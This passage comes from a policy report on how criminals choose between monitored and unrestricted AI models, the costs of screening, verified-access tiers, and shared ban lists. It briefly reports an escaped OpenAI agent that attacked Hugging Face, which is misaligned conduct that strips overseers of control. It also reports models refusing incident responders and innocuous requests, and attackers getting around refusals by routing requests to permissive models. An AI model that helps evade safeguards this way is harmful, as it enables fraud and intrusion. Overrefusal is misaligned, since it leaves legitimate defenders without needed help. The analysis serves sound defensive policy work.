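Talos, Cisco's security research group, had more direct evidence. Programs such as Claude Code leave a log of prompts on the user's own computer, and by August 2026 Talos had collected many of these logs from malicious users. One Spanish-speaking attacker wanted to find weaknesses in small cryptocurrency apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The attacker spent a lot of time trying to persuade a restricted model to help, then switched to an unrestricted one, which did the work quickly. The refusals only delayed the attacker, whose AI agent went on to copy at least one app's database, with records of over 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency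 wallets.

Other people in the same logs didn't switch models. One was building a tool for DDoS attacks and seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. The model began to object only after it had written the basic tool, and the operator kept arguing with it instead of trying another. Talos found that most of the people it studied got restricted models to comply, so they had little reason to switch. Its method probably undercounts those who did, because the logs come mainly from programs that use cloud-based models.

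State hackers may judge AI services differently from ordinary criminals. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that Chinese state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI. DeepSeek's long records would worry an ordinary criminal in China, but a hacker who works for the Chinese state has more to fear from an American company that shares its findings with the US government. He may therefore feel safest using a service that keeps long records, provided his own government controls them.

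### Most forum talk is about mainstream models

The largest study, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), suggests the opposite. The researchers searched more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for words related to AI. They analysed 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025, and later extended the sample to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads. They used software to sort the threads by topic and closely read 3,203 from the original period. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

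In 2023 and 2024, sellers on these forums advertised "Dark AI", chatbots they described as unrestricted and often claimed to have trained for crime. The best known was WormGPT. Many forum members asked for free access, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant sign that anyone had successfully used these chatbots to learn hacking or write working tools. People who said they had developed one of them admitted it was only an unrestricted version of an ordinary chatbot. Discussion of Dark AI has declined since early 2024.

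ChatGPT came up in more threads than any other AI product the researchers counted. Mentions of Claude grew slowly until early 2026 and then rose steeply. The researchers concluded from the threads that mass adoption of Claude for coding began in January, about the same time as in ordinary software companies. Forum members also discussed running open-weight models on their own machines, but complained that these were slow, needed a lot of computing power and gave much worse results.

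The counts can't show whether criminals were moving to open-weight models, as ReliaQuest described, because they covered Claude, Codex, Gemini, Grok, ChatGPT, Perplexity and WormGPT but not Qwen, Dolphin, Mistral or DeepSeek. They also counted threads complaining about Claude the same as threads praising it, and in 2026 a growing number of threads were scams offering fake access to Claude. The finding that criminals adopted Claude and disliked open-weight models therefore rests mainly on the researchers' reading of the threads.

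Open forums also cover only people who talk in public. Professional gangs and state hackers mostly don't, and anyone with a profitable method has a reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had transformed hacking, people would be selling tools and guides based on it, as they have for earlier methods. The researchers found almost none. This is a good argument about techniques that many people could use, but a weaker one about a few skilled groups that have no need to sell anything.

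Aaron Walton, an analyst who deals with attacks at the security company Expel, reached a similar conclusion. He told Axios for its July 2026 article *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open-weight models, which took considerable expertise and computing power. That reason applies less to anyone willing to pay a company to host the model. The same article lists progress in open-weight models among the reasons AI-assisted crime is becoming easier.

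In October the security company CrowdStrike described four previously unknown hacking groups that had used AI between May and August. One worked in Chinese, one in Spanish and English, one in Indonesian and one in Russian. They mostly used versions of Claude, along with open-weight DeepSeek models, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a report in WIRED. The Spanish- and English-speaking group attacked health care organisations in Argentina and compromised at least 15 organisations. The Russian- and Indonesian-speaking groups had less technical skill but broke into several targets. CrowdStrike expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous over the next year (Geller, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*, 2026).

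CrowdStrike could study these four groups because they had all left their AI systems open to anyone on the internet. People that careless about their own servers may also be careless about who records their prompts, so the sample probably overrepresents users of monitored services. Still, the level of monitoring Anthropic applied to those models didn't deter some people who were committing serious crimes.

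### One criminal, several models

Much of the conflict disappears if criminals choose a model for each task. According to Hughes and colleagues, forum members overwhelmingly used Claude for general programming, such as the ordinary software that an illegal business needs. A model has no reason to refuse such a request, and a provider that reads it will see nothing alarming. ReliaQuest's forum users were discussing offensive work, which mainstream models often refuse. The same person could write a website with Claude and attack code with Qwen, which would be consistent with both reports. The fraudster in the earlier example also did better by dividing his work between Services A and B.

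Investigators have found several operations that combined models. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a group that used DeepSeek and another commercial model to attack high-value targets. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report gives more detail on who used which model and for what. The table shows four of its cases.

| Operation | What Claude did | What other models did |
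|---|---|---|
| Network of over 20 deceptive dating apps | Held conversations as more than 4,700 invented people | Suggested replies for paid human workers and produced pictures |
| Phone surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service | Helped design and write the software | Ran inside the finished platform, on local computers |
| Chinese software for planning attacks on radars and air defences | Helped design and write the software | Ran on an internal network, connected to the software |
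| Platform giving virologists in unsupported countries access to AI | Wrote much of the platform's code and edited research documents | Answered biology questions that Claude would refuse |

The dating apps' operator seems to have chosen models for each task by what they did well, rather than by how closely their providers monitored use. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks to at least 25,000 people. The operator's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service, and no single conversation revealed the fraud, so an unmonitored model would have offered little advantage until Anthropic noticed the pattern across accounts.

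In Mali, the developer needed a capable model to build the platform but not to run it. Anthropic's ban stopped further help with the software but came too late to affect the platform, which could still monitor about 25 million SIM cards.

The virologists' platform is the clearest case of users moving because of monitoring. Its operator knew that Claude's safeguards bothered the customers, and changed the platform to send each sensitive biology question to a more permissive model, so the customers never had to choose another service themselves. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 and had partners take down part of the network, but the operator was back within days. Anthropic doesn't claim that the researchers meant to harm anyone, but the case shows how a determined user with a technically skilled supplier can get around a refusal.

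Customers also don't always get the model they chose. Anthropic accuses its competitor Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, of secretly forwarding almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, and accuses DeepSeek, another competitor, of a similar practice. Among the requests from DeepSeek's customers, Anthropic found some from engineers building a case management system for police in a Chinese city. If Anthropic is right, people who chose a Chinese service partly to avoid American companies may have ended up in an American company's records. In another case, a criminal group sold cheap access to "Claude" that was really access to a different model. Forum posts about which models people use may therefore be wrong even when the posters are honest.

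### Who was still misusing Claude?

Providers can see which of their models harmful users choose, and sometimes what those users do next. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic, where they work, had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. From the accounts banned for hacking in that period, they included only those with enough detail to match against ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, so accounts that Anthropic closed before their owners had done much are probably under-represented.

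The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts: how threatening the user appeared, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the damage the user had done or could do. They chose a sum over a product so that a user who had built working malware would still get a substantial score if nobody had yet found a victim. The score measures how much an account should worry a defender, not how much harm it caused.

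The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Users asked for somewhat less help writing malware and more help working inside networks they had already entered. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude to move from one computer to another within a victim's network, but their average score was 56, compared with 47 for all accounts.

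Guru and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that AI users are carrying out riskier attacks, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain some of it. Lower-risk users moving to other AI services could also have contributed. Suppose Anthropic's study had included 400 accounts in the first half of the year, of which 132 (33%) had at least a medium score. If 165 of the lower-risk users then left for open-weight models and nothing else changed, the same 132 accounts would make up 56% of those remaining. The payoff model predicts this, because the people with the most to gain from a better AI model are the last to leave. Guru and colleagues say that the total number of people using AI for hacking is growing, so departures are less likely to explain the whole rise. But we can't tell from shares within a selected group of banned accounts whether the number of higher-risk users grew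 or the number of lower-risk users fell.

### Why did Anthropic find so little misuse of its most guarded models?

Anthropic's September report covers misuse up to August 2026. Apart from the distillation case already mentioned, all of it involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus rather than the more closely guarded Fable and Mythos models. Strict safeguards might have driven harmful users away from Fable and Mythos, but those models may have had few users anyway, or Anthropic may have failed to detect their misuse.

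The distillation case supports the first explanation. Zhipu, the Chinese company known abroad as Z.ai, wanted Fable's answers about hacking before it released its GLM-5.3 model. After Fable's safeguards thwarted the attempt, Zhipu's staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker", according to Anthropic. Few other sources record why a user switched services.

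In a second example, a bird flu researcher outside the United States used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 during weeks of planning experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals. Anthropic attributes this to the safeguards on its better models. It estimates that the older models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less help than a newer model could have given.

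Both users moved to a less guarded model, but they gave up very different amounts of capability. The researcher had to settle for models well below expert level. Zhipu could use another company's best model, and GLM-5.3 turned out to be good at hacking. How much Anthropic's safeguards achieved in each case depended on which other models were available.

The lack of other cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fable had been public for less than three months when the period ended and Mythos was never open to the general public. Suppose a provider finds 40 cases of misuse on its older models in nine months, and a new model has a tenth as much traffic and is available for a third of that time. If people misused the new model at the same rate, the provider would expect to find 1.3 cases and would have about a one in four chance of finding none. Finding none would therefore be very little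 evidence about the new model's safeguards.

Anthropic may also have missed some misuse. Its 30-day record of Fable traffic should make patterns across conversations easier to find, but anyone who got past the strictest safeguards would probably be good at avoiding detection. Investigations also take time, so Anthropic might not have been ready to report in September on misuse that began in July.

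Some harmful users wanted the best models. One Russian-speaking criminal stole access keys from an AI company, then attacked about thirty others in four days. The criminal said they were trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, but every attempt failed. Together with the Zhipu case, this makes deterrence and blocking a better explanation than lack of interest. It doesn't show how many less ambitious people tried Fable, were refused and went elsewhere.

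Other providers' reports don't fill the gap. In *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, Martin (2026) notes that Anthropic gives no overall figure for the misuse it detects, and finds OpenAI's similar reports less detailed about individual campaigns. Google has published a tracker of attempts to distil its models. If one company described 40 campaigns and another 20, the first might have twice as much misuse, twice as many investigators or a greater willingness to publish. These providers all choose their most striking cases, and none can see what a banned user does at a competitor unless the competitor tells it.

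### Grok and people who weren't looking for a lax service

Hackers who compare models are only some of the people who misuse AI. In early 2026, an update to Grok, the model built into the social network X, let users make intimate images of real people without their consent. Grok's makers had promoted it as allowing sexual content with very few restrictions. People used it to make sexualised and violent pictures, and the public reaction included calls to ban X.

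Fake nudes were for sale before X users could get them from Grok. Hughes and colleagues quote a forum seller who in 2023 offered to undress any woman in a photograph for $1, or 90 pictures for $75. The seller claimed to have built the AI with three partners. Customers had to find the forum, trust a criminal with a payment and wait for the result. Asking Grok required no skill and no contact with criminals.

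The fraudster choosing between Services A and B has already decided to commit a crime and is looking for the safest place to do it, whereas many of Grok's users presumably had no such plan and were already on X for other reasons. Suppose 1,000 people would make a fake nude of someone they know if it took one click, but only 50 of them would pay a stranger on a crime forum for one. A provider that adds the one-click feature creates 950 new harmful users. If it removes the feature, those 950 mostly stop, and only the 50 are likely to look elsewhere.

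Restrictions on a popular service can therefore prevent much harm even when determined users can get around them. Hughes and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the existence of the paid services, which suggests that safeguards elsewhere had kept unskilled people from making the images themselves. Weak restrictions do the most harm on a service that already has millions of users, because most of them would never have looked for a less restricted model.

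### How could researchers measure movement between services?

None of these sources tracks the same people from one service to another. Providers could do this by comparing scrambled versions of the phone numbers or payment cards on banned accounts. Suppose Service A bans 1,000 accounts in March, and 120 of their phone numbers appear on new accounts at Service B in April. If sign-ups among A's other customers suggest that 20 would have joined B anyway, about 100 people moved because of the ban. The true number would be higher, since some would have used a new phone number and others would have switched to a model on their own computer.

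Researchers could also use files like those Talos collected to study the use of open-weight models. For every refusal in a log, they could record whether the person tried again, switched to another model or gave up, and whether the new model completed the task. This would show what share of harmful users move and how much harm they do afterwards, which are the two unknowns in the earlier formula for how much of monitoring's benefit survives. But researchers would need files from a broad range of criminals, and would have to look specifically for traces of models that people ran at home.

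To find out whether misuse of its service is rising, a provider could keep an old version of its detection software running alongside the new one. If the old version also flags more accounts each month, better detection can't be the reason. This comparison would have helped Guru and colleagues interpret the rise from 33% to 56%. The provider wouldn't need to store requests long-term, because both versions can check them as they arrive.

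Researchers could also compare services before and after one of them changes its rules, as they did when police closed attack-for-hire sites. This works best if the change affects only some kinds of request. If a provider began blocking questions about hacking but left its rules on fraud alone, a rise in hacking requests at its competitors without a similar rise in fraud requests would be good evidence that the block had pushed harmful users to them. The competitors would have to publish monthly counts, which none of the misuse reports contain.

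Where no provider will share data, it may help to track what sellers charge for fake nudes, which Hughes and colleagues suggest as a rough measure of how well safeguards work. If the price rises after a popular service adds restrictions, buyers have probably lost a cheap alternative. If it stays at $1, the sellers are probably using models the restrictions don't cover, or the people who lost access didn't want the pictures enough to pay for them.

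## What does stricter screening cost honest users, and can verified access lower the cost?

A provider can catch more harmful users by setting its software to flag people on weaker evidence, but it will also flag more honest people. Because honest users far outnumber harmful ones, most of the people flagged by even a very accurate detector will be honest.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1,000 of a provider's million users are harmful, and its detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of honest users. The detector flags 950 harmful users and 9,990 honest ones, so only about 9% of the people it flags are harmful. If the provider banned everyone flagged, it would lose more than ten honest users for each harmful one it removed.

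A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose staff read the flagged conversations and ban 90% of the harmful users and 5% of the honest users the software flagged. They would ban about 1,350 people, and 63% of the bans would be right. But staff may make the same mistakes as the software. If they ban 30% of the flagged honest users, only 22% of the bans would be right.

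The provider could also run the detector only on people who ask about breaking into computers. If there are 20,000 of them, including 800 of the harmful users, the detector flags 760 harmful people and 192 honest ones, so 80% of the flags are right. It misses the 200 harmful users who are doing something else. The 1% error rate probably won't hold for this group, because many honest people who ask about break-ins work in security, and their questions resemble a criminal's. If the detector wrongly flags 10% of the honest people in this group, only 28% of the flags are right.

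An average error rate can therefore hide a large burden on a few people. In the first example, the 1% could consist of 90% of the provider's 10,000 security workers and 0.1% of everyone else. Of the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 560 had used Claude to develop malware. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to try to break into their systems, write similar programs with permission, but a model can't distinguish them from criminals by the request alone.

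Repeated attempts after a refusal are also weaker evidence of harmful intent than they seem. Models sometimes refuse innocuous requests (Rescorla, 2026, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*), which gives honest users a reason to try again.

### Who leaves when everyone has to prove their identity?

A burden on everyone can drive away the people one wants to keep. *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* (Stiglitz and Weiss, 1981) explains why this happens with bank loans. In an invented example, four in five borrowers have a safe project that turns a $100 loan into $120. The others have a risky project that returns $140 seven times in ten and otherwise nothing. The bank can't tell them apart. At 15% interest, both kinds borrow, and the bank gets back an average of $108 per loan.

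If the bank raised its rate to 22%, safe borrowers would lose $2 each, so they would stop borrowing. Risky borrowers would still make $18 if they succeeded, and the bank would bear the loss if they failed. The bank would then get back only $85 per loan. Stiglitz and Weiss concluded that a bank may do better to keep its rate low and turn some applicants away.

An identity check can have a similar effect if a fraudster can cheaply pay to get past it, as with the phone check discussed earlier. The people who leave are those who gain least from the service or care most about privacy, and nearly all of them are honest. Suppose Service A has 900,000 honest users and 300 harmful ones, and a passport check drives away 10% of the honest users and 5% of the harmful ones. The harmful share then rises from about one user in 3,000 to about one in 2,840. The check may still be worthwhile if it makes bans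 harder to get around, since a banned user would need another person's documents to return.

The 90,000 honest people who left may go to Service B, where their payments would help keep the service running for its harmful users. If everyone at B pays $20 a month, its 700 harmful users from the earlier example bring in $14,000 a month, far too little to run an AI service. The new honest customers would add $1.8 million. They would also make it harder for a card network to justify cutting B off, because doing so would inconvenience about 265 honest people for each harmful one, up from about 143.

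A provider can remove a risky feature for everyone instead of asking users for their names, as Mullvad and IVPN did with port forwarding. But security workers often need the same abilities that make an AI model useful for hacking.

### Refused in the middle of an attack

In July 2026, Hugging Face's security staff had to work out what the escaped OpenAI agent described earlier had done inside their systems. They asked leading commercial models to analyze the attacker's commands and code, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), those safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face later named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had "refused a large part of that work".

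The staff switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own computers and used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that it had reduced the attacking models' refusals for its test, so they had fewer restrictions than the models the defenders had first tried to use. OpenAI then added Hugging Face to its programme for verified security customers.

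Critics of strict safeguards used the incident to support their case. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or get "your account flagged" during an attack. Delangue's business depends on open models, and he has long opposed restricting them. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said the safeguards had harmed defence and made American companies less competitive. But in June the same administration had used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that Fable's safeguards against hacking could be bypassed. Anthropic was therefore under pressure to both tighten and loosen its safeguards.

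Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The refusals seem to have done it little harm, because it had the staff and computers to run a large model itself. A small hospital under attack probably wouldn't have the staff or computers to do that.

Rob T. Lee co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident. On the website of SANS, a security training organisation, he advises companies to test an open-weight model before they need one and not to treat an exception process as a fallback. Hugging Face also advises testing a model in advance, partly because the attacker's data, including stolen passwords, stayed inside the company when it ran the model itself. Defenders who follow this advice will need the strict providers less, even for work those providers would allow.

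### A restricted service for everyone and a fuller one for checked customers

With *verified access*, a provider gives vetted customers abilities that it withholds from the general public. Like the insurers in Rothschild and Stiglitz's model, it offers two contracts and lets customers sort themselves. Most people are content with the restricted service. Those who need more have to prove who they are and what they do, which should be much easier for an honest security worker than for a criminal. An established testing firm already has certificates and client reports, which a criminal would have to forge or get by taking over such a firm. The provider would then have a record of what the criminal did.

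The table compares the tiers in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, expanded in October 2026, with those in Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent programme.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Some of the security rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on paid plans | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Extra proof at login; access keys that expire within seven days |
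| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Background checks; devices the organisation controls |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids | The same, plus malware protection on every device |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations, and adults on paid plans | Fewer refusals for defensive work, but not on the newest models | A physical security key for individuals |
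| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Models specialised for security work; fewer refusals on the newest general models | Stronger verification and access controls |

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. None of its tiers permits extortion, DDoS attacks or the mass destruction of data. In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) told one defender by email that approved work might still be blocked by mistake, and that they could report such blocks through a form.

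Members usually have to accept logging. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* said that organisations with zero data retention couldn't join. By October, those already exempt from logging on Fable or Mythos models could join and keep their exemption for internal work. OpenAI decides on zero data retention separately. Customers who have it must set up Private Safety Processing, the encrypted checking system described earlier, before using the GPT-6 Cyber model. For a security firm whose files contain its clients' passwords, the logging requirement may be a bigger obstacle than the identity check.

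Neither company states on its programme page how many customers have joined. *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders*, a summary of an OpenAI announcement from earlier in 2026, describes an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic says its Red Team reviews are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. To judge how well the programmes screen, outsiders would also need to know how many applicants the companies refuse and how many members they later catch misusing their access.

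Verified access can also make flags on everyone else more accurate. In the example at the start of this section, 9,000 of the 9,990 false flags fell on security workers. If 8,000 of the 10,000 security workers join the programme and no harmful users do, the detector wrongly flags only about 2,800 of the remaining users, and 25% of its flags are right instead of 9%. The 2,000 security workers who stay out may be worse off than before, because the provider now has more reason to suspect an unverified person who asks about malware.

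### Selling the results or withholding the model

A provider can also sell a model's results without letting customers give it instructions. Since August 2026, Anthropic has let business customers use Claude Mythos 5 to scan their code for flaws and suggest repairs, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). They can't use the scanner to write an exploit. OpenAI lets approved security firms, such as Accenture and IBM, use its cyber models on their customers' behalf. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that the customers don't get direct access to the models.

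This separates users fairly well, because a software company mainly wants repairs and an attacker mainly wants a working exploit. But a list of unrepaired flaws still helps an attacker. Anthropic describes its scanner as a tool for code the customer owns, but anyone can submit the code of an open-source program.

In the extreme case, a provider withholds a model from the public. Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos Preview to 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that it added 150 more in June, for a total of about 200. Around that time, Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of such a model's hacking abilities.

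Anthropic later released Fable models to the public with hacking help blocked, but in November it paused the general release of new frontier models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause will last until the classifiers improve.

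Withholding a model denies it to every harmful user and nearly every honest one. Suppose 999,000 honest users and 1,000 harmful ones are waiting for a new model, and each honest user would get $20 a month more value from it than from the existing one. A month's delay costs the honest users about $20 million in total, so it is worthwhile if it prevents an average of more than $20,000 of extra harm per harmful user. That seems plausible for a model that can break into a bank's network, but not for one that writes slightly better emails. If a competitor releases an equally good model in the meantime, the delay prevents very little harm.

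### Small firms and foreign researchers

Anthropic has a separate route to Red Team Access for small testing firms. A firm needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and recent evidence of work for a client. A one-person consultancy can't meet the two-tester requirement, however honest it is. Firms also need separate approval for each service they sell to clients. This paperwork is a greater burden for small firms relative to their size, as anti-money-laundering checks were for small banks.

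Independent researchers can apply only for the lowest tier at either company. At Anthropic, bug bounty hunters can get help confirming a flaw but not developing an exploit. Individual applicants also need a physical identity document, such as a passport or driving licence. A refugee whose only passport has expired might fail the identity check before anyone considers her work.

Verification may also be too slow in an emergency. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted only about four days. Organisations can avoid the wait by applying in advance, but those without security staff are the least likely to think of doing so.

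For foreign applicants, Anthropic also considers the laws where the organisation operates, and the risk that someone could divert its access or force it to hand that access over. This is reasonable, since no identity document can show whether a government will later demand a researcher's login. But it means Anthropic can refuse an honest team because of where it works, much as banks dropped whole groups of customers. When Anthropic expanded access to Mythos in June, none of the new partners' countries listed in Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* were in Africa or Latin America. Researchers whom Anthropic refuses can still use open-weight models, but Anthropic then cannot monitor their work.

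### Stolen verified access

A verified account is especially valuable to a thief because the provider has already relaxed its safeguards. In the extortion case described earlier, criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks. A key that expires after seven days would have three and a half days left, on average, if a thief stole it at a random moment. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will no longer allow such keys even in its lowest tier. OpenAI requires individual members to use a physical security key, and accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses the customer has listed.

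These rules stop a thief who copies a password or key and uses it elsewhere. They work much less well against one who controls an employee's computer, because his requests come from the expected device and address. Catching him may depend on comparing the account's traffic with its usual pattern in past logs, so exempting verified customers from logging would remove a protection from some of the accounts thieves most want.

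Opening these programmes to more small firms also creates more accounts to steal. If thieves take over one in 1,000 verified accounts each year, a programme with 200 organisations and 20 users in each will have about four stolen accounts a year. With 5,000 organisations of the same size, it will have about 100. Anthropic's limits of 75 and 25 users in its higher tiers reduce the number of accounts at large organisations without excluding small ones.

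## Can shared information or common rules stop harmful users from moving?

However well one provider vets its customers, the people it refuses can try another. Providers could warn each other about users they have banned, governments could require the same checks everywhere, or suppliers could cut off lax services. Lenders have exchanged warnings about customers for much longer than AI companies have.

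### Why lenders share records

*Information Sharing in Credit Markets* (Pagano and Jappelli, 1993) models when banks choose to share what they know about borrowers. A bank knows how its own customers have repaid but little about newcomers. Sharing therefore becomes more attractive as more borrowers move, as their riskiness varies more, as the credit market grows, and as technology makes records easier to exchange. AI providers seem to meet all these conditions, and their users can move in minutes.

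Banks are reluctant to share borrower records if they fear new competitors. An established bank has learned from its losses which borrowers to avoid, and a newcomer with the same records could learn this without the losses. Similarly, an AI provider that pays investigators to find fraud rings may not want to share their findings with a start-up that has no investigators.

*Information Sharing, Lending and Defaults*, a later study of many countries by Jappelli and Pagano, found more bank lending and signs of fewer defaults where lenders shared information. It made no difference whether a private company or the state ran the system. Countries with shared records may differ in other ways, so sharing may not explain the whole gap.

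A warning about a bad borrower saves a bank money, but most harmful users cost an AI provider nothing, so we'd expect AI companies to cooperate first against people who harm the companies themselves. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) roughly fits this expectation. It reported in April 2026 that the three companies were sharing information to detect Chinese companies copying their models through distillation.

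A shared ban list is more effective the more often it lets providers recognise people whom others have refused. In the earlier example, five providers each admitted 20% of harmful applicants, and 67% got in somewhere. If each provider also recognises half of the people the others have refused, about 48% get in. If each recognises nine in ten, 26% do. But providers can recognise hardly anyone from a list of phone numbers if a new number costs $2. Sharing works much better when they also check something that is hard to replace, such as a passport.

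### What AI companies tell each other

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. In March 2025 they agreed to share information on three subjects. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists these as flaws in models' safeguards, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons. Members may use the shared information only for safety and security.

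According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Their agreement also allows them to share information about "potential threat actors", but neither that document nor the agreement mentions a common list of banned users. Information about someone who sends fraudulent emails to a bank's customers would probably fall outside the subjects the agreement covers, unless that person had found a new jailbreak.

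The forum's members are also mostly companies that already monitor their users. DeepSeek, most hosts of open-weight models and the developer of Grok don't belong to it. The forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models.

Outside the forum, companies share details of particular cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a propaganda operation that OpenAI had shut down in 2024. When Anthropic published a report exposing another operation in 2025, OpenAI recognised from it that the same people were responsible. A shared list might have caught them sooner, and most harmful users never appear in a public report. Even people suspected of working for a state sometimes reuse details that a list could match. In a separate case, one such person had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly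 also been used to send phishing messages.

The table shows how hard it is for a banned user to get around each kind of shared information.

| What a company shares | Example | What a banned user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Account details | An email address or payment card | Get a new one |
| Network details | The servers behind a group of fake accounts | Find another reseller |
| A technique | A jailbreak | Find another jailbreak |
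| A general warning | A published case study | Often nothing |

Network details can expose many users at once. Anthropic says Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fake accounts to copy Claude's abilities, then quickly switched to a second group when Anthropic banned the first. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the same resellers served several companies. A provider that learned about one of these resellers could find customers it had never suspected.

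Companies can share harmful users' techniques without naming anyone, and the information also helps against people whom no provider has banned yet. Anthropic used Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which security staff in other industries read, to publish some of its findings on the methods of the 832 banned accounts. But if all providers build their checks from the same information, the checks will tend to miss the same things, and a trick that works at one provider will work at the rest.

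### Wrongly listed users, privacy and antitrust

In the previous section's example, staff reviewed a detector's flags and banned about 1,350 people, 500 of them honest. Those 500 could still go to another provider. If every provider refused anyone on a shared list, one company's mistakes would shut them out everywhere. Many of them would be security workers who need the tools for their jobs.

Providers could instead refuse only people whom two providers have banned. In the earlier example of repeated applications, 64% of people refused once were harmful, compared with 97% of those refused twice. However, the second ban must be based on separate evidence. If Service B bans someone only because Service A listed him, the record will show two bans based on one company's judgment.

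Someone on a shared list also needs a way to find out they are on it and appeal. American borrowers can see their credit files and dispute mistakes, which the credit bureau must normally investigate within 30 days. Merchants on Mastercard's list of terminated accounts have fewer ways to get off it. AI providers have some reason to keep their evidence secret, because a detailed explanation would show criminals what to avoid. An independent reviewer could examine the evidence without showing it to the user.

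Privacy law limits what providers can put on a shared list. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation accepts fraud prevention as a possible reason for sharing personal data, but it restricts private companies' records of criminal offences and lets people see and correct data about themselves. Scrambling phone numbers before comparing them protects privacy less than it seems to, because there are so few possible numbers that a company with the scrambling method can scramble them all and look for matches.

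American law leaves providers more freedom. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) explains that providers can monitor communications if users consent or if the provider needs to protect its service, and can tell the authorities about an immediate danger of death or serious injury. They mostly have no clear duty to do so.

Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to refuse the same customers, or to offer equally little privacy, may be breaking it. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, whose members face this problem. He told a congressional subcommittee that companies need clear guidance on what security information they can share under antitrust and export control law (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). It would be safer for companies to share evidence and each decide for itself whom to ban, which would also help keep the second ban in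 the example independent of the first.

### A duty to report can reward not looking

Sharing information does little if the laxest providers don't join. A law could require them to take part and also protect strict providers from losing customers to less careful rivals. Shah and colleagues argue for wider agreement on standards partly to prevent competition from causing a "race to the bottom" on safety.

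De Mello Barreto notes that banned users can move to other models or use several at once, and compares two American laws that new rules might be based on. One requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, but doesn't require them to look for it. The other, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, requires banks to keep records of customers' identities and transactions and to report transactions above certain amounts.

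The first law is easier to defend under the Constitution. The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government but not by private companies acting on their own. If a law forced companies to search their users' messages, a court might treat the companies as working for the government. Appeals courts have upheld the reporting law because companies remain free not to search.

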